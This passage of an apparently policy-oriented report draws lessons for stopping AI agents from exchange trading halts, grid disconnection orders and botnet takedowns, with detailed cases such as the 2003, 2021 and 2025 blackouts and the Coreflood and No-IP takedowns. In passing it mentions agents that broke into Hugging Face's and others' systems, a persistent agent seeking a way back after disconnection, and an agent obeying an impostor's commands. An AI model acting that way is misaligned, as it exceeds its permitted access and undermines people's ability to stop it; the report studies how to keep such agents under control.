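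Halting several markets together still took some human effort. Before each halt, the New York Stock Exchange opened a conference call with the other exchanges and the regulators. The CME did not receive the data feed that announced the halt to the stock exchanges, so its staff stopped the related futures by hand when they heard of it on the call. That took about a minute, during which traders exchanged about 4,400 contracts. Options exchanges also had to cancel about 5,000 trades that reached the official record after the halts began. All of these organisations knew each other, had agreed on the trigger and were already on the phone. Marketplaces that wanted to halt the same agents would need at least that much preparation.

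Restarting also followed a set procedure. Exchanges generally accepted new orders and cancellations during the halt, then held an auction to set the reopening price. On some exchanges, members could choose in advance whether a halt would cancel their waiting orders. Since October 2020, the CME has restarted its stock index futures five minutes before share trading resumes, so that share traders have a recent price to go by.

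### Do traders rush to sell before a halt?

A halt that traders can predict may make a crash worse. If they expect trading to halt when the market falls 7%, they may rush to sell at 6%, and their selling triggers the halt. Economists call this the magnet effect.

China seemed to provide an example in January 2016. Its new circuit breaker paused trading for 15 minutes when an index of large companies fell 5%, and closed the market for the day at 7%. The Trade reports that the breaker halted trading on its first day, January 4. It closed the market early again on January 7, and the regulator suspended the rule that evening. A committee that advised the SEC later cited evidence that selling in China had intensified as prices approached the 7% limit, and recommended raising the first US threshold back to 10%.

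The economist Hui Chen and co-authors compared theoretical markets with and without a circuit breaker. The breaker generally lowered prices, according to MIT Sloan, the business school where Chen works. One plausible reason is that investors pay less for a share they may be unable to sell when they most want to.

In the US in March 2020, by contrast, researchers at the WFE, the exchanges' international trade body, found that traders tended to hold back from aggressive selling just before the halts. The MWCB Working Group adds that the index fell 6.07% on March 11 and then reversed before reaching the 7% threshold for a halt. The one member of the group who had also sat on the SEC's advisory committee now agreed that the threshold should stay at 7%. But three of the four halts began within six minutes of the opening, which left little time for a rush to sell. The group also had no data on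 how traders would behave near a 20% fall, which would stop trading until the next day.

The magnet effect may depend on how long the next halt will last and how close it is. In China, the threshold for ending the trading day was only two percentage points beyond the threshold for a short pause. The US rules of 1997 had much the same design, and regulators suspected that it had added to the selling after the first halt. Under the present US rule, the first halt lasts 15 minutes, and the threshold for ending the day is another 13 percentage points away. This explanation fits all these episodes, but they are too few to confirm it.

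Agents could produce a magnet effect too. Suppose the marketplace announced that it would limit purchases of cups once the week's orders reached 15,000 cartons. At 14,000, an agent responsible for keeping its branches supplied would have good reason to order early. EU exchanges must publish their policies on halts but may keep the exact parameters secret. Reid and colleagues suggest something similar for agents.

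### What a marketplace for agents could copy

The conditions for joining are the simplest thing to copy. EU exchanges must set rules for how members use their kill functions, check firms before admitting them and review them every year. Members must also test each new algorithm in a separate system before using it in the market. Such a test might well have revealed the misunderstanding between the café chain's agent and the seller's.

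An exchange must also monitor orders, both from each member and in total, and issue alerts within five seconds. A marketplace that did this would detect the surge in orders from the 300 café companies. It could also copy how EU exchanges correct false stops. They block unusually large orders automatically, but must have a way to let a particular order through when the member asks. A café chain that needed extra cups for a festival could request the same exception.

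Some of these rules would make it harder for a platform to use its off switch against rivals. An EU exchange that limits how many orders members may send per second must have a policy of treating them equally, unless the limit targets a particular member. It must also publish its rules on suspension. If Amazon's marketplace followed similar rules, a general limit on shopping agents would apply to Amazon's own agents too.

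Brokers check the orders of the customers they let into the market and answer to the regulator if the checks fail. There is no obvious counterpart for AI agents. A firm that vouched for agents in this way could help a marketplace that cannot examine thousands of small deployers itself, but somebody would have to pay for the service, and the firm would need enough money at stake to take the job seriously.

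### Where the comparison breaks down

The market-wide halt works because everyone accepts one number, the S&P 500, as a measure of trouble. A marketplace for cups could use prices or total orders, but agents that write code, send email and fill in forms have no common measure. A limit on messages might have stopped the agents in OpenAI's tests, but it would also stop many agents cooperating on ordinary work. Someone would have to judge what the messages were for, which a formula cannot easily do.

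Exchanges also know who their members are and can shut them out, which nobody can do on the open web. Hugging Face could not have suspended the agents that broke into its systems in July, because they had no membership to suspend.

Finally, most of what an exchange halts exists only in its own records and those of a few closely connected firms, which is why the options exchanges could cancel 5,000 trades after the March 2020 halts. The cup marketplace could cancel an order in its records, but that would not undo the cup maker's work. Waiting is also safer in a stock market. An investor who cannot trade for 15 minutes may lose money but still owns the same shares when trading resumes, while an agent that stops halfway through a sale can leave the customer with neither the money nor the goods.

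## What do power grids show about orders to disconnect?

A short halt on a stock exchange rarely hurts anyone badly, but cutting off people's electricity can kill them, and so can failing to cut it off in time. Many companies own the power stations, lines and local networks in a large grid, and a fault in one company's equipment can black out the others' customers within minutes. North America therefore has detailed rules on who may order a disconnection, who must obey and what happens if nobody acts fast enough.

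### Planned and unplanned islands

All the generators on an interconnected grid turn in step, at 60 hertz (cycles a second) in North America and 50 in Europe. The frequency falls when customers draw more power than the generators supply. If it falls too far, protective equipment disconnects generators to save them from damage, which makes the shortage worse. Operators or automatic switches can keep such a failure from spreading by islanding, which means opening the lines between one part of the grid and the rest so that each part runs alone.

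An island stays powered only if the supply inside it roughly matches the demand, so planners need to know in advance where the grid might split. *Automatic Underfrequency Load Shedding*, a standard from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), requires them to identify areas that could become islands, including any designed to detach, and to prepare for a power shortage in each.

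Islanding tries to keep both sides of a divided system working, whereas quarantine isolates the faulty part. The cup marketplace could do something similar by no longer passing orders to other companies' systems. The wholesaler's bookings would stop growing, but the café chain's branches could still buy milk and any cups sellers had in stock. This would work only if the marketplace could fill those orders without the systems it had cut off.

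Small generators follow a different rule under IEEE 1547, the main US technical standard for them. They must detect an unintended island, which is a section of the grid that local generators keep powering after it has been disconnected from the rest, and stop supplying it within two seconds. If a utility disconnects a street to repair a line and rooftop solar panels keep feeding power into it, the repair crew may touch a live wire, and equipment may be damaged if the utility reconnects the street while it is out of step with the grid. The standard has separate provisions for planned, controlled islands.

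Under a similar rule, each helper agent would stop when it lost contact with its parent agent, without waiting for an order that might never arrive.

### Orders to companies the coordinator does not own

A reliability coordinator monitors the grid across many companies' territories and does not have to own any of their equipment. NERC's *Reliability Coordination* (2017) requires the coordinator to address threats to the grid by acting directly or by giving orders. A company that receives an order must comply unless the action "cannot be physically implemented" or "would violate safety, equipment, regulatory, or statutory requirements".

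That list does not include losing money or disagreeing with the coordinator's judgement. A company that cannot comply must tell the coordinator, and it must be able to produce a copy of any safety or legal requirement it relied on. The companies and the coordinator must keep voice recordings for 90 days, which makes it harder to dispute later who ordered what.

The coordinator has both the right and the duty to act. NERC grades many violations by severity, but it always gives a coordinator's failure to act the most severe grade. Under such a rule, OpenAI's on-call staff would have needed as careful a justification for letting the agents run on June 27 as for stopping them.

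The duty to obey also applies outside emergencies. NERC widened it after the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) argued that such orders should be mandatory at all times, and FERC approved the revised standards in *Order No. 817* (2015). Companies therefore don't have to argue about whether a worsening situation counts as an emergency before they obey.

Below the coordinator, NERC's *Transmission Operations* gives two other bodies similar powers, with the same grounds for refusal.

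| Who | Main job | Whom it can order to act |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability coordinator | Watches a wide area of the grid | All the companies below, including generators and local distributors |
| Transmission operator | Runs the high-voltage lines in part of that area | Balancing authorities, generators and local distributors |
| Balancing authority | Keeps supply and demand equal | Transmission operators, generators and local distributors |

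Transmission operators must also help each other when asked, if they can, but only if the operator asking has already taken comparable emergency measures. So an operator can't ask its neighbours to cut power to their customers while it spares its own.

Coordinators can also disagree about whether there is an emergency. Under NERC's *Coordination Among Reliability Coordinators*, the one that sees an emergency in its area draws up a plan, and another affected coordinator must carry it out even if it sees no emergency, unless that would break a safety, equipment or legal requirement. The rule allows some unnecessary stops to avoid missed ones, which makes sense where a missed stop can black out half a continent. It would be riskier among rival marketplaces, because any of them could declare an emergency to shut out a competitor's agents.

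### Cutting off customers to save the grid

The harshest order a coordinator can give is to shed load, which means cutting off some customers to keep the rest of the grid running. Operators try other measures first. The emergency plans that NERC (2026) requires include calling off maintenance, rerouting power and changing what each generator produces. The plans must also allow operators to shed load by hand quickly enough to help and, as far as possible, without cutting circuits that serve critical users. MRO's *Managing Periods of Bulk Power System Instability*, guidance from a regional reliability body in the middle of the continent, calls load shedding "a last resort". It describes an event in which load was shed despite plenty of warning. Operators quickly decided how much to shed, and the member companies carried out the cuts.

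When people are too slow to disconnect a circuit, automatic switches called relays do it. Each relay measures the frequency where it is installed and cuts off a chosen circuit if the frequency drops below a set level, without needing a message from anyone. The distribution companies usually own the relays, but a regional planner designs the scheme that the companies must follow.

NERC requires the scheme to cope with a shortage of up to 25% of demand. If customers in an island want 10,000 megawatts (MW) and the generators supply only 7,500, the relays must cut enough demand to stop the frequency from collapsing. Planners must test the scheme in simulations at least every five years, and must review its performance within a year if the frequency in a real island falls far enough to trigger the relays. They must also answer written comments from the companies before making a scheme final, so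 a distributor that thinks it bears too much of the burden can object at that stage, but not once the frequency is falling.

### Ohio, August 2003

The blackout of August 14, 2003 affected an estimated 50 million people in eight US states and Ontario and cut off 61,800 MW of demand, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14, 2003 Blackout in the United States and Canada* (2004). It began in northern Ohio, where three high-voltage lines touched trees and failed between 3:05 and 3:41 p.m. Their load shifted to other lines, and another important line failed at about 4:06. The blackout then spread as far as New York in a few minutes.

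Investigators concluded that the local utility, FirstEnergy, could have prevented this by cutting off about 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron before the last of those lines failed. That is less than 3% of what the blackout eventually cut off. Nobody gave the order. FirstEnergy's alarm software had failed that afternoon without its operators realising, and the regional coordinator's monitoring tools were not working properly either. The area also had no relays set to cut demand when the voltage fell. Both organisations had the authority to order the cut, but neither understood how bad the situation was.

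The first of the task force's 46 recommendations was to make the reliability standards mandatory, with penalties, because the industry had largely policed itself until then. Congress did so in 2005. Much like the grid's rules in 2003, the standards for telling other companies about a withdrawn credential are now well developed but mostly optional.

Another recommendation was to shield operators who shed load under approved guidelines from "liability or retaliation". An operator who blacks out part of Cleveland to prevent a larger blackout will anger customers, and if the plan works, nobody will see the blackout it prevented. Without protection, the safest choice for the operator personally is often to wait. Protection from retaliation matters too, because an employee may fear a manager more than a lawsuit. Staff who halt an expensive AI test could have the same fear.

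The proposed protection covered only people who followed a plan that somebody else had approved, so it would not have protected an operator who cut off a competitor's customers on a whim. It has not become a general rule in American law, and operators' protection depends largely on state law and their contracts.

### Texas, February 2021

An order to disconnect customers can cause harm even when it is correct, as happened in Texas. During a severe winter storm, frozen equipment and a shortage of gas shut down many power stations just as people needed more heating. Early on February 15, the grid's frequency stayed below 59.4 hertz for more than four minutes. If it had stayed there for nine, protective equipment would have begun to disconnect more generators, and most of the state could have lost power for weeks. ERCOT, which runs the Texas grid, ordered utilities to cut off power to some customers.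 The frequency stopped falling at 59.302 hertz, just above the 59.3 at which the first relays would have acted.

At the worst point, ERCOT had ordered 20,000 MW of cuts. Millions of people lost power, some for as long as four days, and the state later attributed 246 deaths to the storm, most from cold. The order was almost certainly right, because a complete collapse would have left everyone without power for longer. But the people who froze at home had no say in the order and got no benefit from the power that stayed on elsewhere.

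Better preparation would have made the order less harmful. The utilities had meant to rotate the cuts so that nobody was without power for long. But they had to keep supplying circuits that served hospitals and other critical users, and had reserved others for the automatic relays, which left too few to rotate. They also cut power to some gas facilities that fed power stations, because nobody had told them these were critical. FERC's *Order Approving Extreme Cold Weather Reliability Standards EOP-011-4 and TOP-002-5* (2024) described protecting such gas facilities as essential to running the grid reliably. An authority that halts agents could make the same mistake if it didn't know which agents emergency services depended on.

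In 2023 the Texas Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that ERCOT had sovereign immunity, which is government bodies' protection from lawsuits. This immunity goes further than the 2003 task force's proposal because it applies whether or not ERCOT followed an approved plan. It also left people who had lost relatives or property unable to sue ERCOT. Whoever halts agents may also need some protection, but this case suggests that how to compensate people harmed by a justified halt should be decided beforehand.

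Texas has since changed who loses power first. Senate Bill 6, a 2025 law, applies mainly to sites that use at least 75 MW, which includes many new data centres. Those that connect after 2025 generally need equipment for disconnecting them when utilities are shedding load. ERCOT can also have some large users switch to their own backup generators before the shortage becomes that severe. A data centre that had to agree to this before it was connected knows in advance that such an order may come.

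The law does not let ERCOT disconnect a data centre because of what an AI agent there is doing. Even if it did, a data centre with backup generators could keep the agent running.

### Spain and Portugal, April 2025

The blackout of April 28, 2025 is the best recent evidence that a well-rehearsed automatic stop can work as designed and still fail. More than 50 million people lost power, for as long as 16 hours in parts of Spain, according to *Anatomy of a Blackout*, Power Magazine's summary of the final report.

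This time the problem was high voltage, not a shortage of power. Many Spanish solar and wind farms helped to hold the voltage down, but only in proportion to the power they were producing. When some of them reduced their output, the voltage rose. Protective equipment then disconnected other generators, and each disconnection left the grid less able to hold the voltage down. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing from the association of European grid operators, describes the main steps.

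| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | Generators near Granada disconnect, with a loss of 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | Another 727 MW disconnects near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | A further 928 MW disconnects across five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | The frequency falls, and Spain and Portugal begin to drop out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The ordinary power lines to France disconnect |

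Spain had equipment that could have lowered the voltage, but staff had to connect it by hand, and about 42% of its capacity was still unconnected at 12:32. Automatic load shedding started in both countries, but it was designed for a power shortage and falling frequency. Disconnecting customers doesn't lower a high voltage, and in this case it probably pushed the voltage higher.

Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, had already reported that its defences activated as planned but could not isolate an incident of this kind. It had an obvious interest in saying so, but the expert panel, led by people from two unaffected grid operators, reached much the same conclusion and recommended new defences against rapid changes in voltage. Similarly, a marketplace that automatically halts agents when orders surge would fail to detect an agent that was sending out customers' personal data one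 record at a time.

The separation from France worked much better. Apart from a small area of southern France, the rest of Europe had no disturbance, but the separation did not protect the area that was cut off.

Many of the disconnections that caused the collapse were safety measures. Protective equipment cut off each generator to prevent damage, and Power Magazine reports that some generators were cut off at lower voltages than the rules allowed, or before the voltage had time to settle. Rooftop solar panels, most of which the grid operators could neither see nor control, also disconnected.

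Agents that halt themselves could cause the same kind of cascade. Suppose ten sellers' agents share weekly orders for 16,000 cartons of cups, 1,600 each, and each agent has a safety rule to stop if its orders exceed 1,700. If one stops for an unrelated reason, the other nine get almost 1,780 each, so they all stop and nobody can buy cups, even though every agent has followed a sensible rule. To prevent this, somebody would have to check the agents' rules together, as the panel wants grid operators to do with generators' settings.

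### Reconnecting in the right order

Restoring a grid is harder than switching it off, because supply and demand must stay in balance at every step. Spanish operators started some power stations without outside electricity and built small separate grids, called islands, around them. They also brought in power from France and Morocco. Several islands failed, including those in Galicia and Andalusia, and neighbouring areas had to supply those regions instead. Portugal had its whole grid back at 12:22 a.m. and Spain at about 4 a.m.

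According to Power Magazine, the restart was slower because phones and radios failed at distribution companies and power stations, and because solar panels that nobody could control made the small electrical islands unstable. The panel recommended clear rules for when solar panels may reconnect, joint training and realistic restart tests at least every three years, and at least 24 hours of voice communication that doesn't depend on public networks.

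The cup orders would need a similar sequence. The marketplace should first clear the queue of repeated orders, then have the two firms agree on what "accepted" means, and let the chain's agent buy for one city before it buys for all of them. The staff also need a way to reach each other that doesn't depend on the marketplace or a model provider, in case they have had to shut one of those down.

### A coordinator for agents

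A coordinator could have dealt with the original cup orders much faster than the firms could by themselves. It could instruct the marketplace, the chain and the wholesaler at the same time, without passwords to any of their systems. The packaging seller could not refuse on the grounds that it was making money from the orders, but the wholesaler could refuse to pause its bookings if pausing them would break the law. If the chain could not find all its helpers, it would have to tell the coordinator, which could then ask the marketplace to block the helpers' tokens.

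The hardest part may be keeping the coordinator independent. In 2003 the companies that NERC oversaw funded it indirectly through membership dues, and the task force thought this made it hard for NERC to act forcefully. The task force recommended funding NERC through a charge on the use of power lines instead. A coordinator for AI agents would have the same problem if it relied on fees from Amazon and a few other large marketplaces. The task force also warned against letting reliability rules become "a smokescreen for noncompetitive practices".

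### Why agents are harder to coordinate

Grid operators share physical measurements that show when something is wrong. In normal conditions, the frequency is almost the same everywhere on a connected grid, so a relay in one state can detect a shortage that began in another. The blackout in Spain and Portugal showed that even a grid can rely too much on one measurement, but engineers could agree afterwards on what the voltage had been. With agents, people may disagree about whether any harm is happening. The government and Anthropic still disagreed about Fable 5 after both had seen the same report.

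Like an exchange, a grid has a known membership, except for rooftop solar panels, which were part of the problem in Spain. Like those panels, most agents are small, numerous and unknown to anyone who might need to stop them. A persistent agent, unlike a generator, might also look for another way back in after being disconnected.

Finally, each area of the grid has one reliability coordinator, so a power station's operators know whose orders to follow. An agent doesn't belong to any one area, so several coordinators could give it conflicting orders. The café chain's agent, for example, might run on a server in Ireland, use a model in Virginia and buy cups in Germany. Grid coordinators can settle such a conflict because they all work under the same standards, but coordinators for agents would first have to write theirs.

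## What do botnet takedowns show about stopping machines that belong to others?

Exchanges and grid operators can give orders because their members have agreed to obey, but the owners of computers in a botnet have made no such agreement. A botnet is a network of computers that someone has secretly infected with malicious software (malware) and controls remotely. Criminals use botnets to steal passwords, send spam or knock websites offline by flooding them with traffic (a DDoS attack). *Host Attack Graph for Botnet Propagation* (2026) mentions recent takedowns of botnets of up to 19 million machines.

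The people who run a botnet don't want to stop it, and the authorities often don't know who they are. Others can stop it only by acting on the infected computers or on the servers and domain names those computers depend on. The owners are usually innocent people in many countries who don't know their computers are infected. When the FBI traced victims of Coreflood, a botnet that stole banking details, it found a police department, three airports, five banks and about 20 hospitals or health care companies, according to the Justice Department's *Coordinated Law Enforcement Action Leads to Massive Reduction in Size*.

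### Ways to stop a botnet

In a centralised botnet, each infected computer gets its instructions by regularly contacting a command server, which it usually finds through a domain name such as example.com. In a peer-to-peer botnet, the infected computers pass instructions to one another.

| Method | What it does | What it leaves behind |
|---|---|---|
| Seize or block the domain names | Infected computers can't find the command server | The malware, which may keep running |
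| Redirect the names to a safe server, called a sinkhole | The same, and it shows which internet addresses have infected computers | The malware, which may keep running |
| Send a stop command from a substitute server | The malware stops, at least until the computer restarts | The malware, inactive |
| Send a removal command | The malware deletes itself | The flaw that let it in, and any other malware |

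Blocking the command server is often not enough. Coreflood's malware kept collecting people's financial information when its server did not respond, according to the Justice Department's *Department of Justice Takes Action to Disable International Botnet*.

A stop command worked on Coreflood because the malware obeyed whoever controlled its server. Virus Bulletin's *Department of Justice shuts down Coreflood botnet* (2011) pointed out that many newer botnets check that commands come from their real operators. This check blocks the police as well as rival criminals. A well-secured agent should also ignore commands from strangers, unlike the one that obeyed someone using a copied display name. An authority therefore can't rely on sending agents a stop command unless their deployers have arranged for it beforehand.

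Peer-to-peer botnets are even harder to stop. *Dogged Russia-based botnet dismantled after 23-year run* (Kapko, 2026) attributes the long life of one, Sality, to this design. US authorities led an operation against it with Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania on August 31, 2026, according to *Years-long Europol-backed effort dismantles global botnet controlling 1m devices* (The Brussels Times, 2026). *International effort shuts down long-running Sality botnet* (Kitson, 2026) reports that US agencies seized domain names while the security firm CrowdStrike helped them cut off the infected computers.

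### Where the authority came from

The authority for a takedown has ranged from a voluntary agreement to a search warrant.

| Takedown | Authority | What it reached | Notice to owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conficker, from 2009 | Agreement among companies and domain registries | Several million domain names | No systematic notice |
| Coreflood, 2011 | US government's civil suit, with warrants | 5 servers, 29 domain names and hundreds of thousands of US computers | Through internet providers, with a right to opt out |
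| No-IP, 2014 | Microsoft's civil suit | 23 domain names with millions of customer names under them | None beforehand |
| Emotet, 2021 | Police powers in eight countries | Hundreds of servers, and infected computers worldwide | Through national cybersecurity teams |
| Web shells, 2021 | US search warrant | Hundreds of US servers | By email, afterwards |
| PlugX, 2024–25 | Nine US search warrants | About 4,258 US computers and networks | Through internet providers |

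### Conficker and a coalition without legal powers

Conficker began infecting Windows computers in November 2008. Every day the malware used a formula to generate 250 domain names and checked each one for instructions. Its author knew the formula and could take control of millions of computers by registering just one of the names.

Security researchers worked out the formula and tried to register or block every name first. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study for the US Department of Homeland Security, describes how the researchers formed a coalition with Microsoft and the registries, the organisations that manage names ending in .com, .org and so on. ICANN, which coordinates the domain name system, waived its fees. Conficker's author responded with a new version that would generate 50,000 names a day under 116 endings from April 1, 2009. The coalition had less than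 three weeks to win over registries in more than 100 countries, and the vast majority cooperated.

The coalition largely kept the author from reaching the infected computers, but it overlooked two domain names in March. In all, nearly a million computers updated to the new version. The coalition also shut down a few legitimate websites whose names happened to match the formula's output, and restored them soon after the owners complained. It made so few of these mistakes partly because members looked into each name that already had an owner. Some analysts interviewed for the study said that China had taken over such names without checking.

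No law gave the group this power. A few registries said blocking the names would break national rules, and some wanted a court order before acting on a name that already had an owner. Others later withdrew from blocking the new version's names, partly because of the cost. Police from several countries followed the group's email lists but were unable or unwilling to contribute formally. Many members did the work on nights and weekends.

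Blocking the names did not clean the computers, and at least five million were still infected at the time of the study. Nobody had identified the malware's author. Some members called the clean-up an "absolute failure", though they judged the rest of their work more favorably. The study relied on interviews with 15 members, who also reviewed a draft, and nobody knows what the malware's author would have done with the computers.

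Members recommended that a future group hire two or three staff, record its decisions and keep shared data at a neutral site. Marketplaces that wanted to shut out the same agents would need something similar, because they would be sharing customer information with competitors.

### No-IP and the customers Microsoft cut off

A private company can also ask a court for authority. Microsoft has sued many botnet operators. The *Order to Show Cause re Preliminary Injunction* in one case lists Microsoft's claims, including trademark infringement, trespass to chattels (interfering with someone else's belongings), and computer fraud under the same federal law that Amazon used against Perplexity.

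In June 2014 Microsoft took this approach to No-IP, a company that gives fixed names to computers whose internet addresses keep changing. Customers used the service to reach home cameras and small websites, and criminals used it to control malware. Boscovich, a Microsoft lawyer, wrote that Microsoft applied to a Nevada court for an emergency order on June 19 without notifying No-IP. A week later the court gave Microsoft control of 23 of No-IP's domain names.

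Microsoft meant to block only the malicious traffic, and it promised in its court filing, which DShield quotes, that legitimate activity would proceed "with no disruption". But when it took over the names on June 30, a technical error cut off legitimate customers as well. No-IP's *Update* (2014) reports that nearly 5 million customer names stopped working and 1.8 million websites and devices became unreachable. Microsoft had listed 22,000 names as abusive, less than half a percent of those that stopped working. One customer commented that the outage had cut off the cameras used to check on an infirm mother who lived alone.

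Microsoft returned the domains on July 2 and 3, but it took nearly a week for the last users to get back online (Lemos, 2014, *No-IP Domain System Users Return Online After Microsoft Takedown*). Microsoft had accused No-IP of doing too little despite numerous reports, while No-IP said that a quick email or call to its abuse team would have been enough. In the settlement, Microsoft accepted that No-IP had not knowingly helped the criminals. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected to Microsoft's legal theory and to the lack of notice to No-IP and its millions of innocent users.

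Hiding a planned takedown from criminals makes sense because they could move their botnet within hours. The case for hiding it from an intermediary such as No-IP is much weaker, unless there is evidence that the intermediary is helping the criminals. No-IP knew how its own system worked and might have warned that Microsoft's servers would receive billions of queries a day. The judge had heard only from Microsoft, so had little chance of learning this.

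Private companies still sue over botnets. In *Google LLC v. Does 1-25* (2025), Google obtained a restraining order against unidentified people who were selling access to infected devices.

### Coreflood and the court's conditions

The US government took more care with Coreflood in April 2011. It sued 13 unidentified defendants for fraud and illegal interception, and used warrants to seize the botnet's servers and domain names. A temporary restraining order let the government use its own server to reply to infected computers with a command to stop the malware. The malware started again whenever a computer restarted, so the server had to keep repeating the command.

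The order covered only computers in the United States. The government promised not to look at anything stored on them. Owners who wanted to keep the malware running could opt out. Internet providers passed notices to infected customers. The FBI also planned to send a removal command, but only to computers whose owners had consented in writing.

Between April 13 and 22, the number of daily signals from infected computers fell by nearly 90% in the United States and by more than 75% abroad, according to the Justice Department's *Government's Supplemental Memorandum in Support of Preliminary Injunction* (2011). Foreign computers received no stop command, so the command probably explains only a small part of the fall. The government thought it also helped that the malware could no longer update itself, which let antivirus companies catch up, and that notified owners were cleaning their computers.

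The stop command gave owners time to make repairs. One hospital network found that about 2,000 of its 14,000 computers were infected, and it could work on them without losing more data.

The government has since taken the same approach to other botnets. In its 2015 case against the Dridex botnet, the Justice Department relied on federal statutes that let a court order an end to ongoing fraud or illegal interception. When it went to court over the Kelihos botnet in 2017, the department wrote that its actions had "successfully crippled" the earlier botnets it cited.

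### One warrant for hundreds of computers

Prosecutors have since used search warrants to remove malware from computers without the owners' consent. Until December 2016, a US magistrate judge could generally issue a warrant only for property in the judge's own district, one of 94. A change to Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure now lets one judge issue a warrant for infected computers in five or more districts. Officers must make reasonable efforts to notify the owners.

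In early 2021, hackers exploited flaws in Microsoft's Exchange email software to plant web shells, small programs that let them control a server remotely. Many owners removed them, but hundreds remained at the end of March despite public warnings. The FBI then obtained a warrant, copied the remaining web shells of one hacking group and sent each a command to delete itself, as the Justice Department (2021) announced that April. NetSec.news' *FBI Removes Malicious Web Shells from Hundreds of Corporate Exchange Servers* (2021) reports that people thought this was the first such clean-up since the rule changed. Prosecutors had already used the new rule to redirect computers infected by the Kelihos botnet.

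The FBI did not fix the flaws in Exchange or look for other malware, so another hacker could have broken into the same servers the next day. The FBI emailed the owners afterwards or asked their internet providers to tell them.

Removing PlugX, malware that hackers working for the Chinese government used for spying, took much longer to arrange. The French security company Sekoia found the server that controlled the malware in September 2023, and French police had taken over the infrastructure by July 2024, according to Courthouse News. The FBI tested the removal command to make sure it did not affect a computer's legitimate functions or collect its contents. The first US warrant came in August 2024 and the last expired on January 3, 2025, the Justice Department says. Ten other countries set up their own legal framework for the clean-up and sent 59,475 removal commands to 5,539 internet addresses,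 according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese PlugX Malware Deleted in Global Law Enforcement Operation*.

### Do takedowns last?

Police often have to take down the same malware twice. In January 2021, police in eight countries took over the servers of Emotet, a botnet that criminals used to spread other malware. They sent infected computers an update that removed Emotet on April 25, but criminals had begun to rebuild it by November.

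Operation Endgame, a campaign that Europol coordinates, has had a similar problem. In June 2026 it hit StealC, malware that steals passwords, and two other networks (Fadilpašić, 2026, *'27 million stolen login credentials have been recovered'*). A November operation targeted StealC again and removed the Gootloader malware from more than 100 servers (Otto, 2026, *International operation dismantles malware networks, exposes 6.4 million stolen credentials*). *Justice Department strips malware blamed for US cyberattacks* (Phillips, 2026) links Gootloader to ransomware attacks on at least 44 US victims.

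The best-measured takedowns are of websites that sell DDoS attacks, often for a few dollars a month. In *Assessing the Aftermath*, Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025) followed two waves in which police in several countries seized these sites.

| | December 2022 | May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Services seized | 48 | 11, nine of them for the second time |
| Services that returned | 25 | 11 |
| Median time to return | 19 hours | 42 hours |
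| Effect on attacks worldwide | Down 20–40% | Minimal |

The sites that returned had 80–90% fewer visitors, and some operators gave up for good. But the fall in attacks lasted about six weeks at most. This disappointing result is more credible because some of the researchers had helped the police with the operation. An earlier study, *DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019), found that one of 15 services seized in December 2018 had a popular new site within three days. Its operator had registered the new site's domain name six months earlier.

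These services have to win back customers, so botnets may recover at a different speed. Cheap warnings have sometimes worked about as well as seizures. Vu and colleagues cite a British campaign in which police spent a few thousand pounds on search adverts to warn people that DDoS attacks were illegal. Attacks on UK targets stopped growing for six months while they rose elsewhere, though the effect disappeared soon after the adverts ended. Warnings might work better on those who deploy faulty agents, since most of them are not trying to break the law.

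### May officials change a computer without the owner's consent?

The main argument for acting without the owner's consent is that waiting for it leaves the owner and other people exposed. Malware can steal the owner's passwords and use the computer to attack strangers, and many owners never learn of the infection or don't know how to remove it. The web shells that the FBI deleted were still in place after weeks of public warnings.

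One objection is that a judge can't consider the circumstances of hundreds of computers at once. EFF (2016) made a related argument about an FBI hacking investigation in which a single warrant covered "an arbitrary and in theory unlimited number of computers". It argued that the US Constitution requires warrants to be much more exact. The FBI searched those computers for evidence, which is more intrusive than deleting one known file, but the objection about numbers applies to both. A command that worked in testing could also damage an unusual machine, such as one that runs hospital equipment, and owners who hear about it only afterwards can't object in time.

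Prosecutors have responded mainly by limiting their operations. They identified each web shell by its exact location, tested the PlugX command and promised to leave owners' data alone. Courts have accepted that the harm is urgent. In the Kelihos case, *United States v. Levashov*, the court found good cause to believe that "immediate and irreparable harm" would follow without an order.

These decisions are weaker precedents than they look, because hardly anyone has argued the other side. Coreflood's operators never appeared in court, and nobody represented the owners of the infected computers. The government's standard also seems to have loosened. In 2011 it asked owners for written consent before removing Coreflood, but in 2021 it removed web shells without asking for consent.

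The distinction it drew in 2011 between a temporary stop and removal still seems useful. An owner can undo a temporary stop, so asking first matters less. Removal is permanent, so doing it without consent should require evidence that a temporary stop would not be enough.

### What carries over to agents

Botnet takedowns work without the operator's cooperation, and often without anyone knowing who the operator is. The same approach would help with agents like the ones Hugging Face had to cut off without knowing whose they were. Suppose an agent with no known deployer starts ordering cups through stolen accounts, from servers in three countries. The marketplace can block the accounts, the hosting companies can shut down the servers and the model provider can refuse the requests. Coreflood shows that a US court can also act against unidentified defendants, as long as someone can tell it which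 servers or domain names to cover.

An agent that relies on a model provider resembles a centralised botnet, with the model in place of the command server. The Coreflood takedown suggests that the provider might do better to send a faulty ordering agent an instruction to place no more orders and end the task than to stop responding. This would work only if the chain's program recognised the instruction, so providers and deployers would have to agree on one in advance. Agents that run published models on many separate machines would be more like the Sality botnet, with no central point to block.

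International cooperation would have to be much faster for AI agents than it has been for botnets. PlugX had been in use since at least 2014, so another 11 months between finding its server and obtaining the first US warrant may have made little difference. The same delay would matter more for the café chain's agent, which places an order every two minutes.

### Where agents differ from botnets

Malware does nothing for the owner of the computer it infects, so the owner loses nothing when it is removed. Most agents do legitimate work, and deleting the café chain's agent would also stop its milk orders. No-IP is therefore a better guide than Coreflood to what could go wrong. A company that hosts thousands of customers' agents would be in No-IP's position, and an order to stop all the agents because of a few faulty ones could do more harm than the faulty ones.

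Owners of infected computers are also in a different position from companies that deploy agents. They don't know about the malware and have no way to turn it off, so police act for them. A deployer chose to run its agent and can usually stop it, so the first step can often be to call the deployer. The botnet cases are a closer match when agents break into other people's machines and keep working there, as OpenAI's did in July.

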